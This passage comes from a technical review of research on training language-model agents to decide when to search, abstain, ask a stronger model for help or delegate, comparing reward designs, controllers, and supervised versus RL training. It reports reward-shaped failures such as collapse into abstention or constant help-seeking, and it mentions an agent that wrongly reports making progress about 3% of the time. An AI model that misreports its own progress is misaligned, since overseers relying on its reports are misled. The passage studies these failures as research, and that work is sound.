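| PopQA | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% | 0.293 | 18.8% |
| Natural Questions | 0.407 | 97.8% | 0.404 | 20.5% | 0.395 | 9.2% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.521 | 99.4% | 0.434 | 36.2% | 0.373 | 13.1% |

The prompted model searched Wikipedia even for medical questions, where irrelevant results made its answers worse. Self-play trained it to search much less on those questions, and on Natural Questions it kept nearly all of its F1 with about a fifth of the searches. Results were worse on EntityQuestions, which covers obscure people and places. The supervised model searched far too little there, but the self-play model also scored 0.087 lower than it would have by searching almost every time. The penalty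 for searching can't justify that loss, because Eisenstein and colleagues made it so small that it would only break ties between equally good answers. The model had learned a search habit that suited its training questions better than EntityQuestions.

Direct supervision was better than self-play at teaching the model to recognize what it remembers. Eisenstein and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly each model favoured a plain answer over a hedge. They call this a test of calibration, but it measures discrimination. The supervised model's ranking was the best on BioASQ and PopQA, with the self-play model slightly behind, and the two models differed little on the two new datasets. This is to be expected, since all three copies of the model in self-play have the same memory and the game mainly rewards them for knowing what their tools are good for.

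In another version, the asker's prompt identified each helper. F1 hardly changed, but whether a helper answered plainly or hedged became much less informative. An asker that can identify the PubMed helper can trust it on medical questions and ignore the hedges, so the helpers gain little by hedging honestly. I find this the most instructive result of the study, because a few extra words in a prompt were enough to break the link between honesty and reward.

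### Rewards that remove abstention

Most search agents are rewarded only for right answers during training, so guessing can earn reward and abstaining never does. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. They deleted the evidence for a set of questions from the search engine's documents and told the model it could abstain. Before RL, it abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

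Much of the model's original caution was indiscriminate, so losing it was only partly a loss of self-knowledge. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. But an agent that never gives up can't hand over a task when its search has failed. MASH's reward has the same gap, because it encourages the model to search but not to admit that the search found nothing.

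An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty λ for wrong answers and give 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 0.1 sets it at about 0.09.

Yang and colleagues show that standard GRPO removes this threshold. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts abstain and the other six are wrong. Each abstention then scores +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should abstain only when it has almost no chance of being right, but within 50 steps it was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions. Leaving out the division restores the effect of the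 penalty.

This probably explains part of the collapse that Gul and colleagues saw, and a similar one in Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), *To Answer or to Abstain*, which used a fixed reward for abstaining. When a search agent was trained from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 led it to abstain 99.9% of the time. A model that had first learned to search from demonstrations didn't collapse like this, but larger rewards for abstaining made it more reliable while greatly reducing the number of right answers it gave.

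Their solution, abstention-aware RL, brings back an estimate of the model's ability. Before training the model to abstain, they measure p, the fraction of its attempts at each question that are correct. The reward for abstaining is then 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1 that they adjust during training if the model abstains more or less than expected. With γ = 1 and p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.70 and answering earns 0.30 on average. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so the model should answer. Ignoring the adjustment during training, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 lowers the value of p at which answering and abstaining earn the same reward from 0.5 to about 0.25.

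| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Based on ability, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Based on ability, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

These figures are averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, after training on demonstrations. With γ = 0.2, the agent was slightly more reliable than with a fixed reward of 0.2, and the share of questions it answered correctly was 4 percentage points higher. The improvement seems real but moderate. It also weakens the claim that rewards make capability labels unnecessary, although RL needs graded attempts anyway.

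### What to charge for help

In theory, the penalty for seeking help should reflect the helper's real cost relative to the value of success, but in practice it is mostly a training setting. Gul and colleagues chose among penalties based on the results, and Eisenstein and colleagues wanted the penalty only to break ties.

A penalty for seeking help can easily go wrong even if it seems reasonable. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to decide when to call a translator for tasks in 22 languages. Some of these languages, such as French, are well represented online, and others, such as Hausa, are not. The model could call the translator up to twice per task, and the table gives its use as a share of that maximum.

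| Charge for translating | Multiple choice, scarce languages: score | Use | Maths, scarce languages: score | Use | Multiple choice, common languages: score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3% | 1.4% | 30.1% | 7.3% | 82.3% | 0% |
| None | 76.0% | 66.2% | 62.8% | 92.7% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Flat charge per call | 48.7% | 1.4% | 51.5% | 27.8% | 82.0% | 0.3% |
| Group-based charge | 50.2% | 1.5% | 42.2% | 22.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
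| Gated charge | 74.5% | 47.5% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 80.7% | 19.7% |

Without a penalty, the model translated nearly everything, including questions in languages it already understood. With a flat penalty of 0.1 per call, it almost stopped translating multiple-choice questions, even though translation raised its score in scarce languages by 0.27. Under the rule h − p > c, it should have kept translating. It probably stopped because it rarely translated to begin with, so it had few chances to learn that translation helped before the penalty trained it to stop.

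The group-based penalty for seeking help, which uses the same formula as Gul and colleagues' mildest penalty, fails for a different reason. It applies whenever at least one unaided attempt in the group is right. A model that can't read a question with four options still has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer, so the probability of at least one right answer in eight unaided attempts is 0.90. The model is then penalized for help it needed. The reward relies on the same lenient capability label as before, which says a model "can solve" a question if any attempt is right.

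Jayarao and colleagues penalize a model for seeking help only if enough of its unaided attempts are right. If the threshold is six out of eight, the penalty applies less than 1% of the time to a model guessing among four options and 96% of the time to one that is right nine times in ten. With this rule, the model kept nearly all the benefit of unpenalized translation in low-resource languages and used translation considerably less.

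Changing the size of the other penalties didn't help, as every setting tested suppressed translation to the same level. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When every attempt in a group is correct, that division makes a penalty of 0.01 for asking for help discourage asking as strongly as a penalty of 0.5.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, also found that a simple penalty for each search made models search too little. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way could answer only 36% of the questions for which it chose not to search. They got better results by first training the model to answer both with and without search. They then measured how often it succeeded without search, and trained the decision to search separately, on labels made from those measurements. This raised the 36% to 45%, and average accuracy over seven datasets from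 33.2% to 36.0%. A model that always searched averaged 38.1%.

Kim and colleagues also use labels. Their small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempts each training problem 16 times alone, and if it succeeds at most 12 times, it earns a reward for asking. They keep this reward until the model has asked, because rewarding only right answers can make it ask too often. After training, it asked on about 20% of problems in a moderately hard set of maths problems and 85% in a much harder one. Before training, it had tended to ask more on the easier problems. The cut-off acts like a penalty for asking, since the model is rewarded for asking only when its chance of solving the problem alone is 0.75 or less, however much the stronger model would help.

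### New helpers and new prices

A very good helper can prevent the model from learning when to ask. Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer, and in every training run the model was asking about everything within 50 steps. The best policy was still to answer known questions without help, but always asking is easier to discover. The group-based penalty may also contribute, because once every attempt asks, the group has no right answer reached without help, and asking is no longer penalized. This is a concern for agents that consult human experts, who are expensive and may be right nearly every time.

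A trained habit of seeking help often carries over to unfamiliar questions, though models don't always seek help at the right rate. The translation policy kept 94% of the benefit of free translation on multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages it hadn't trained on, and 85% on maths. MASH, trained on HotpotQA, asked too often when tested on TriviaQA. It tried to search for 26% of the questions that the original model always got right, whereas the DPO model abstained on 5%. These extra searches do little harm when a search engine is available, and MASH's accuracy was 68%, but a human helper would notice the unnecessary requests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that RL on database tasks also improved agents' decisions about when to ask a person for help on software tasks, and that training on software tasks did the same for database tasks.

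Changing the helper is harder to assess, because a different helper also changes the value of help. Kim and colleagues swapped in stronger models that their small model had never consulted. The small model kept most of the benefit when the new helper answered directly. When the helper reasoned at length first, the benefit depended on whether the small model could see unfinished reasoning, and hiding it could lower performance substantially. A policy trained on usable replies cannot predict that a new helper will run out of space before it answers.

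Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, prepare for such changes by varying the available helpers and their prices from one training task to the next. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, also reads a short description of each helper model. With helper models it had never used, it still did better and cost less than GPT-5 coordinating the same set. On FRAMES, a set of factual questions that require several sources, it scored 73.8% at 35 cents per question, while GPT-5 scored 54.8% at 81 cents. However, switching from the familiar helpers raised the agent's cost from 9 cents to 35 and lowered its score on a set of customer-service tasks from 80.2% to 48.8%. Every coordinator did worse with the new set, so much of the fall probably comes from the helpers rather than from poor decisions about when to use them.

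Most of the other policies have one penalty for seeking help built into their weights. If an expert becomes twice as busy, a designer can quickly change a threshold on an explicit confidence, but changing the penalty or the courage setting requires another training run. Using the probability that the model assigns to searching partly avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues ranked questions by this probability and allowed searches only for those at the top. With the number of searches fixed, the trained models' rankings led to better answers than choosing questions at random, while the prompted model's ranking barely did. A designer could therefore adjust how often the agent searches without retraining it, but would need graded examples to find the right cut-off, as with any other token probability.

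## The case for a separate helper that decides when to intervene

Token probabilities, stated confidence and help-seeking learned by RL all rely on the agent to judge when it needs help. The remaining approach gives that judgement to a second model, which follows the agent's run and learns from how earlier runs ended. Training the second model doesn't change the agent's weights, so the agent can't lose abilities, and the method works with closed models that return only text. Moving the judgement to a second model also loses little if models are barely better than outsiders at judging themselves, as Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues found.

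Leaving the decision to the agent can also work badly. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (2026) told Qwen3.5-9B not to answer when unsure, so that a 27-billion-parameter model could take over. The pair did hardly better than the small model alone. A separately trained signal recovered much more of the large model's performance.

Min and colleagues gave the main statement of this view in February 2025. The model they call a helper works more like a controller, because it decides when to call in help from elsewhere and does none of the task itself.

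### An agent that looks for moved objects

Their test is Situated Instruction Following, a simulated house where an agent carries out a person's requests. The person may give only a vague hint about where an object is, and may then move it or walk to another room. The agent reads a text description of what it sees and picks an action from a fixed set, such as going to a room or exploring it. The easier tasks are plain pick-and-place, while the harder ones add the vague hints and moved objects.

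Min and colleagues used two base agents, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on runs by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An agent gets help either from a stronger model that chooses the next action, or from a search in which the agent generates up to five candidate actions and a scoring model picks the best. The stronger model for GPT-4o-mini is GPT-4o. For the LLaMA agent, it is another LLaMA model of the same size, fine-tuned on perfect solutions to the training tasks.

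### Predicting success from each state

The controller starts from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a piece of work as well as its result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, describes the standard early result for maths, in which scoring every step worked significantly better than scoring only the final answer but required 800,000 human labels. Min and colleagues avoid human labels. They run the agent, label every state in a run with that run's outcome, and fine-tune a model to predict the label. The model's output, p(s), is the estimated probability that the agent will succeed from state s.

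Outcome labels are easy to collect but reveal little about individual actions. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that all the actions in a run get similar scores when the question is about the eventual outcome, but different scores when it is about what each action contributed. A model trained on outcomes may therefore be better at recognizing that a run will fail than at finding the step where help would prevent the failure.

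Deciding when to stop an agent only requires spotting runs that will fail. Min and colleagues stop the agent once 1 − p(s) crosses a threshold set on other tasks. On 40 of the harder tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether GPT-4o-mini would succeed 90% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right about 77% of the time. The rule let four failing runs continue and stopped none that would have succeeded. A more recent monitor for a coding agent, in *Learn then Bet* (2026), saved 34% of the tokens with a false-positive rate of 14%, but the share of submitted patches that were correct rose only from 18.3% to 21.6%.

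The same scores can also identify whole tasks to hand over. Using a score threshold to replace runs with perfect recorded solutions raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23% to 75%. Min and colleagues compare this with 38% for handing over 30% of tasks at random. This comparison overstates the benefit of thresholding, because reaching 75% must have required replacing at least 21 of the 40 runs, and replacing 21 at random would already give about 63%.

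### Why a threshold fails step by step

Now suppose help lasts for one step at a time. If the controller requests help whenever p(s) is low and lets the agent continue when p(s) recovers, the agent can stay in trouble even though each request improves its next state. Say the agent has a 0.2 chance of finding a toy. The stronger model sends it to a better room, and its chance rises to 0.5. That is above the threshold, so the agent takes over again, misreads the hint as it did before and wanders off. Its chance drops back to 0.2, and the controller has to request help again.

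Min and colleagues call this toggling. They illustrate it with a run in which the thresholded agent keeps returning to states with a low chance of success, while an agent that gets help at random steps finishes the task at step 10. They don't report how often toggling happens.

The results mostly support the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at 48% of the harder tasks when it made 1.2 random requests to GPT-4o per task, and at 65% with 4.0. When a threshold decided when it asked, it succeeded at 30% with 0.9 requests and 45% with 2.5. Across both agents and both forms of help, thresholding did worse than random requests in seven of eight comparisons on these tasks. But most of those gaps are one to four tasks, and the thresholded agents usually made fewer requests. In one large exception, GPT-4o-mini got its help from search and reached 50% with 2.5 thresholded requests, against 32.5% with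 3.9 random ones.

Thresholds can fail badly, but they don't always. ReDAct's perplexity thresholds did slightly better than random deferral. Accurate prediction doesn't prevent such failures. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions cut one agent's success by 26 points.

Tests on recorded runs can't detect toggling, because the recording stays the same whatever the controller does. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an untrained critic score each proposed action after looking up how similar actions turned out in the past. In one test on recorded web tasks, a perfect reviewer corrected the three lowest-scoring actions in each task. Simulated success rose from 2.1% to 23.7%, compared with 34.9% for a reviewer who knew which actions were wrong. Zeng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge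 that the simulation leaves out how a correction would change later states, which is the source of the problem according to Min and colleagues.

### Pricing help and planning ahead

A controller can avoid toggling if it takes into account what will happen after the agent gets control back. Min and colleagues build one in five steps:

1. Run the agent 21 times on each training task, triggering help at random with probabilities that range from 0 to 1. Count which states follow each state, with help and without it.
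2. Train process reward models to predict success from each state, with help and without it.
3. Put a price r on each request, with success worth 1, and find the best choice in every recorded state by dynamic programming. This method computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats until the values stop changing.
4. Read off the expected number of requests per task. If it exceeds the budget, raise r and solve again. If it falls short, lower r.
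5. Fine-tune a language model to copy the resulting choice, help or no help, in every recorded state.

Solving again takes minutes and needs no new runs, so one set of recordings serves any budget.

The rule for asking follows from splitting the value of a state in two. Let S be the chance of eventual success from that state and M the expected number of requests from there on, both under the best policy. Leaving aside a discount for later events, the value is

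V = S − rM.

If the agent gets help now, the value is S₁ − rM₁, where M₁ includes the present request. If it carries on alone, the value is S₀ − rM₀, where M₀ counts only requests it will make later. Help pays when the first is larger, which rearranges to

S₁ − S₀ > r(M₁ − M₀).

Help is worthwhile only if the gain in success exceeds the penalty per request, c, times the number of requests it adds. For a single decision, help adds one request, so the rule reduces to the earlier h − p > c. Over many steps, it can add much less than one request, because help now may make a later request unnecessary.

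Suppose help in some state raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent gets help now, it will make 1.2 requests in total on average, compared with 0.9 if it doesn't. Since that is only 0.3 more requests, help is worth requesting at any penalty per request below 1. An agent that treated this as its only chance to ask would refuse at any penalty above 0.3. In a toggling state, however, help now saves no later requests and barely changes the outcome, so a planner that accounts for this won't ask, however low p(s) is.

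The paper defines extra use differently, multiplying each expected number of requests by the matching probability of success before subtracting. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.51 instead of 0.3, so help is worthwhile only when r is below 0.59. The weights don't follow from V = S − rM, and when success is unlikely even with help, they can make the rule favor help more instead of less. If help raises the probability of success from 0.05 to 0.10 and the expected number of requests from 0.5 to 1.5, it is worthwhile only when r is at most 0.05, but the weighted formula allows it for any r up to 0.40. Tuning r to the budget corrects the overall amount of help but not which states get it, so an unweighted version might do better.

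### One request instead of eight

The table shows the LLaMA agent's results when the better-trained LLaMA model provides the help. For random and thresholded requests, the percentages are the target shares of states in which to request help.

| | Harder tasks: success | Requests per task | Pick-and-place: success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 0 |
| Help at every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60.0% | 4.6 |
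| Random, 10% | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| Random, 30% | 50.0% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Threshold, 10% | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| Threshold, 30% | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Controller, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Controller, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% | 1.6 |
| Controller, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 | 64.9% | 2.9 |

On the harder tasks, the controller scored within five points of constant help with about an eighth of the requests. At about one request per task, random timing was 15 points worse and thresholding was 20 points worse.

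Each column covers only 40 test tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 points, and the controller's lead over random requests is six tasks. Each score has a standard error of nearly 8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference between them. The similar pattern on pick-and-place makes luck a slightly less likely explanation. When the help is search, most of the advantage disappears. The controller reached 45% with 1.4 requests, against 43% for random requests at the same rate.

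When the penalty for each request was low, the controller also asked for help more often than dynamic programming predicted, making 2.2 requests per harder task instead of 1.1. When the penalty was high, the prediction was exact. Someone who pays an expert by the hour would want to budget for extra requests.

The saving is somewhat artificial. The better-trained LLaMA model costs no more to run than the agent it helps, so a designer who had it would use it for every step. The experiment is better read as a test of when to intervene. The figures are also weak evidence of how much a controller would add to a current coding agent, because GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3B are far weaker than current models and all the tests took place in one simulated house.

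A more basic limit is that someone has to visit the states in advance. Twenty-one runs on each of 1,000 training tasks, at the run lengths in the table, come to roughly 90,000 requests for help, which is feasible for a small model to answer but not for an engineer. A table of states also works only where runs keep returning to the same states, as they do in a house with a few rooms. Two attempts to fix the same bug rarely produce identical text, so they rarely share states. *TRIM* (2026), which routes single reasoning steps between models, offers one way around this by treating the true state as hidden and tracking the probability of each possible state.

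Min and colleagues split the training tasks by whether the planned policy ever led to a state missing from the table. At the middle penalty setting, the controller succeeded at 63% of the fully covered tasks and 49% of those with missing states, which may also have been harder. A controller trained only on the states along the best path, rather than on every recorded state, succeeded at 29% of the tasks with missing states and made more than three requests per task.

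Help can also lead the agent into states it can't handle. When the penalty for requesting help was high, about 75% of the failures on harder tasks involved invalid actions by the LLaMA agent in states unlike those in its own training. Min and colleagues attribute this to frequent help, but the high penalty produced the fewest requests, so frequency can't explain the failures, though unfamiliar states still might.

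### Leaving help in place for longer

Several later systems use simpler methods than dynamic programming to avoid returning control to an agent too soon. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) uses two thresholds for a robot's predicted chance of success. Help begins when the prediction falls below the lower threshold and ends only when it rises above the higher one. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) calls in a language model when the agent starts to repeat itself, lets the model take two actions, and then returns control without checking whether the agent has recovered.

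*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) uses a controller that hands a task from a small agent to a larger model and never hands it back. The controller adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, and switches once the total is high enough for that task. On ALFWorld's household chores, a 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded at 12.7% of tasks alone, and a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded at 50.7%. The one-way handover reached 45.5%, compared with 31.3% for step-by-step deferral at about the same cost.

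This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that help at scattered steps usually did better than help for the rest of the task. The two results are consistent if the timing rule matters more than the length of the help. Lei and Huang's step-by-step baseline uses a threshold to decide when to defer, a method that did poorly in the simulated house, and they didn't test random steps. Their small agent was also so weak on its own that returning control to it was seldom a good idea.

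Switching models may itself hurt performance. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) swapped models partway through software tasks. A stronger model taking over did best without the weaker model's transcript, whereas a weaker model taking over from a stronger one did worst without the transcript. A controller that switches back and forth would need to handle the two directions differently.

### Does the decision need a separate model?

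In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on newer models and longer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash does the task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives advice when called. The controller is a table of 24 situations, defined by how far the run has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. It uses training runs to compare the average results of consulting and carrying on in each situation, after subtracting a penalty for each consultation. The method therefore doesn't need to revisit exact states or use a process reward model. Fifty training tasks were enough for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

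| Success rate | Software bugs | Terminal work | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Advice when the agent system chooses | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Advice at random points | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Advice at every chance, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Advice by a fixed rule | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Advice by the learned table | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
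| Stronger model alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On software bugs, the learned table scored 20 points higher than random timing with about the same amount of advice, and the whole system cost less than half as much as the stronger model. With 50 test tasks and three runs of each, this is better evidence for a separate controller than the household results. The gain didn't carry over to terminal work, where tasks vary more and a fixed rule did as well as the learned table.

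When the model that coordinates the agent's work decided when to ask for advice, it asked only 0.41 times per bug, usually near the end. The agent also ignored relevant advice, which was the main fault in 58% of the failures that remained under the learned table. Min and colleagues avoid this by letting the helper act directly.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCollab* that no outside controller is needed. At every step, their agent has to state whether it is making progress. If it says no, a larger model takes over for a few steps, and for longer after repeated failures. On a set of difficult web-research questions, the small model alone scored 18.3%, the large one alone 34.6%, random switching 22.3% and this method 33.9%. Some of the gain comes from the large model also making the opening plan. The agent's own verdict was still useful, and in this setup the agent wrongly reported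 progress only about 3% of the time.

The results may differ because Gao and colleagues ask the model for a verdict at every step and let a program act on it, whereas Sowietzki and colleagues' coordinating model had to decide for itself whether to call the advisor. "Did the last step help?" is also an easier question than "Will I succeed?".

A separate model isn't necessarily a better judge, either. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) had language models watch a student solve brain teasers and choose when to step in. The models intervened far more often and much earlier than people did, including when the student would have solved the teaser alone. The case for a separate controller therefore depends on training it on outcomes. *R2V Agent* (2026) gives a trained router both the small model's uncertainty and a verifier's scores.

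### New labels, same training method

Min and colleagues' method still ends with supervised fine-tuning, but the labels come from planning over recorded runs instead of from an annotator who guesses the best moment to intervene. Training the controller changes neither the agent nor the stronger model, so the labels stay accurate until someone replaces one of them. A new budget, however, requires new labels and another round of fine-tuning.

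Other systems also use a separate helper to decide when to intervene. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a supervised router to decide whether a coding agent should try again cheaply after a failed attempt or call a larger model. The router learns from the outcomes of each option. At one setting, it solved more problems than always calling the larger model, at 35% of the recovery cost.

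Lei and Huang point out that a "don't hand over" label can mean either that the agent is doing fine or that the larger model would fail too, and the agent's run alone doesn't show which. They therefore run both models on every training task, and use a third model to mark the right moment to hand over only on tasks where the agent failed and the larger model succeeded.

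## Is supervised fine-tuning itself the problem?

Min and colleagues' controller was trained with SFT and worked reasonably well, but it never had to do the tasks it was judging. The disagreement is about the harder case, where the same weights both solve problems and judge whether they can. Some argue that imitation is the wrong way to teach this because it changes the ability the model is learning to judge. Others blame particular labels and losses. ConfTuner supports the second view, since it improved calibration by fine-tuning with a different loss and no RL. Eisenstein and colleagues' supervised model also supports it, since it was slightly better than self-play at ranking the questions it could answer from memory.

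### Solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained six open models to read a question and, before attempting it, choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. Four models were from the Qwen3 family (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) and two were from OLMo2 (7 and 13 billion). Each model had one training run on maths problems, from grade-school to competition level, and another on multiple-choice science.

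Five graded attempts by the untrained model gave each question its label, and four methods then used the same labels:

- SFT on the bare label, "self-solve" or "delegate".
- SFT on a written reason followed by the label. The model wrote the reason itself after being told the label.
- The same, with reasons from a much larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B.
- RL with GRPO, in which the model writes its own reason and decision and earns +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

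The researchers judged each trained model's decisions against five new attempts at the test questions. Their main measure is macro-F1. For each decision, F1 combines precision (how often the decision was correct when the model chose it) with recall (how often the model chose it when it was correct). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two decisions, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. Always choosing "self-solve" scores only 0.43 on Qwen3-4B's maths questions.

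The table averages the results over the six models. "Ability kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before.

| Training | Maths: macro-F1 | Ability kept | Science: macro-F1 | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| SFT, bare labels | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| SFT, own reasons | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| SFT, teacher's reasons | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
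| RL | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

The average for bare labels combines two very different outcomes. In maths, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B kept 89% and 84% of their ability and judged almost as well as they did after RL (0.76 against 0.77, and 0.73 against 0.75). The other four models kept between 2% and 13% of their ability. A plausible cause of this loss is that a model trained only to write one of two labels stops working through problems. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when developing CalibSFT. The version trained only on the stated confidence, and not on the reasoning and answers, was far less accurate than their other versions.

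Over three passes through the science data, Qwen3-4B's decisions under bare-label SFT increasingly matched the original labels and agreed less with its new results. The model was learning to describe what it could do before training. After RL, by contrast, 4.5% of capability labels changed across eight maths and code tests, less than the roughly 5.4% that would change if an unchanged model were sampled twice.

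RL needed a warm-up, however, because GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, and an untrained Qwen3 model chooses "self-solve" nearly every time. Yang and colleagues first trained the Qwen3 models on questions where 16 attempts had produced both decisions. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose "self-solve" on 484 of 490 maths questions and its macro-F1 stayed at 0.49. With the warm-up, it rose to 0.77.

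### When SFT keeps the model's ability

RL could have outperformed SFT only because SFT damaged the models, and SFT's learning rate was ten times RL's in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues therefore tried gentler versions of SFT on the two smallest Qwen3 models, with three runs of each. Each cell shows macro-F1, then ability kept.

| Training | 1.7B, maths | 4B, maths | 1.7B, science | 4B, science |
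|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, tuned learning rate | 0.64, 72% | 0.67, 97% | 0.58, 85% | 0.60, 89% |
| SFT with a penalty for drifting | 0.63, 91% | 0.66, 98% | 0.60, 92% | 0.59, 90% |
| SFT mixed with ordinary tasks | 0.63, 95% | 0.75, 100% | 0.55, 82% | 0.61, 96% |
| SFT with RL's warm-up questions | 0.69, 72% | 0.71, 97% | 0.59, 82% | 0.65, 89% |
| SFT of a small set of added weights | 0.73, 99% | 0.62, 100% | 0.51, 100% | 0.54, 100% |
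| Classifier on the frozen model | 0.70, 100% | 0.71, 100% | 0.55, 100% | 0.56, 100% |
| RL | 0.84, 100% | 0.85, 103% | 0.66, 101% | 0.67, 102% |

The mixed version gave equal weight to self-assessment examples and to correct solutions the model had written before training. On maths, it preserved all of the 4B model's ability and closed a little under half the gap between ordinary SFT and RL. It was less successful elsewhere, and on science the 1.7B model still lost 18% of its ability.

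The fifth and sixth rows matter most for the dispute because those methods left the model's ability almost or entirely unchanged, so the labels can't have gone far out of date. The RL-trained model's judgments were still better by 0.11 to 0.23, so outdated labels can't explain the whole difference. A small set of added weights may have too little capacity for the task, as Yang and colleagues suggest, and the frozen classifier can't reason before deciding. Neither result shows that full SFT would fail if it preserved the model's ability and kept the labels current.

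RL's advantage was also much smaller in science. On Qwen3-14B, SFT with the model's own reasons scored 0.61, against 0.57 for RL. SFT with the teacher's reasons tied with RL on the 4B and 8B models. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths and tested it on science, SFT with its own reasons was again slightly ahead, at 0.53 against 0.51. RL did better in the other three transfer tests. RL training on maths or science also raised macro-F1 on Python problems, from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the 1.7B model and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for the 4B model.

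Methods with no further training came surprisingly close to RL in maths. On Qwen3-4B's maths questions, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 and sampling agreement over five answers scored 0.78, while RL scored 0.80 in the main comparison. In science, sampling agreement was clearly better than RL, at 0.75 against 0.64. The methods without training had a threshold tuned on 500 graded questions, and they need at least one full answer before they can decide, whereas RL needed only about 150 tokens per maths question. That is an advantage for an agent about to start a long task, but sampling may be the better choice if attempts take little time or compute.

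Some of RL's success in maths also came from recognizing the type of problem. Yang and colleagues shuffled the trained model's decisions within each of the three maths collections, so it still delegated the same number of competition problems, but at random. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. Random decisions across the whole test would score about 0.47, so roughly 70% of the improvement over chance came from delegating more often in the harder collections. Across the six models, choosing the right questions within a collection added 3 to 10 points to macro-F1.

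That smaller part seems to include knowledge of the particular model. On 722 coding problems, the RL-trained Qwen models' decisions followed their own success rates more closely than they followed the success rates of OLMoE, a model from another developer. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when the model's own was held constant. A rule that delegated the problems OLMoE failed most often scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the Qwen models, even though it used 32 graded attempts at every problem.

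### Delegating the right questions

A model can delegate about the right number of questions and still delegate the wrong ones. After SFT with the teacher's reasons, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions itself, and it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, which is worse than always choosing "self-solve".

The model made the wrong decision on 21.0% of the questions and chose "self-solve" 0.6 points too often overall. So it kept 10.8% of the questions although it couldn't solve them, and delegated 10.2% although it could. More than half of the questions it delegated were ones it could solve, and it kept more than half of the ones it couldn't. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in the overall rate, but the user still gets wrong answers and pays for unnecessary help.

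The RL-trained model's decisions were right 87.8% of the time. In a separate test, the RL-trained Qwen3-4B sent 73 of 490 maths questions to Qwen3-235B, and the pair got 80% right. Sending 73 questions at random would have given 72%, so the eight-point gain comes entirely from choosing better which questions to send.

### The argument that SFT calibrates

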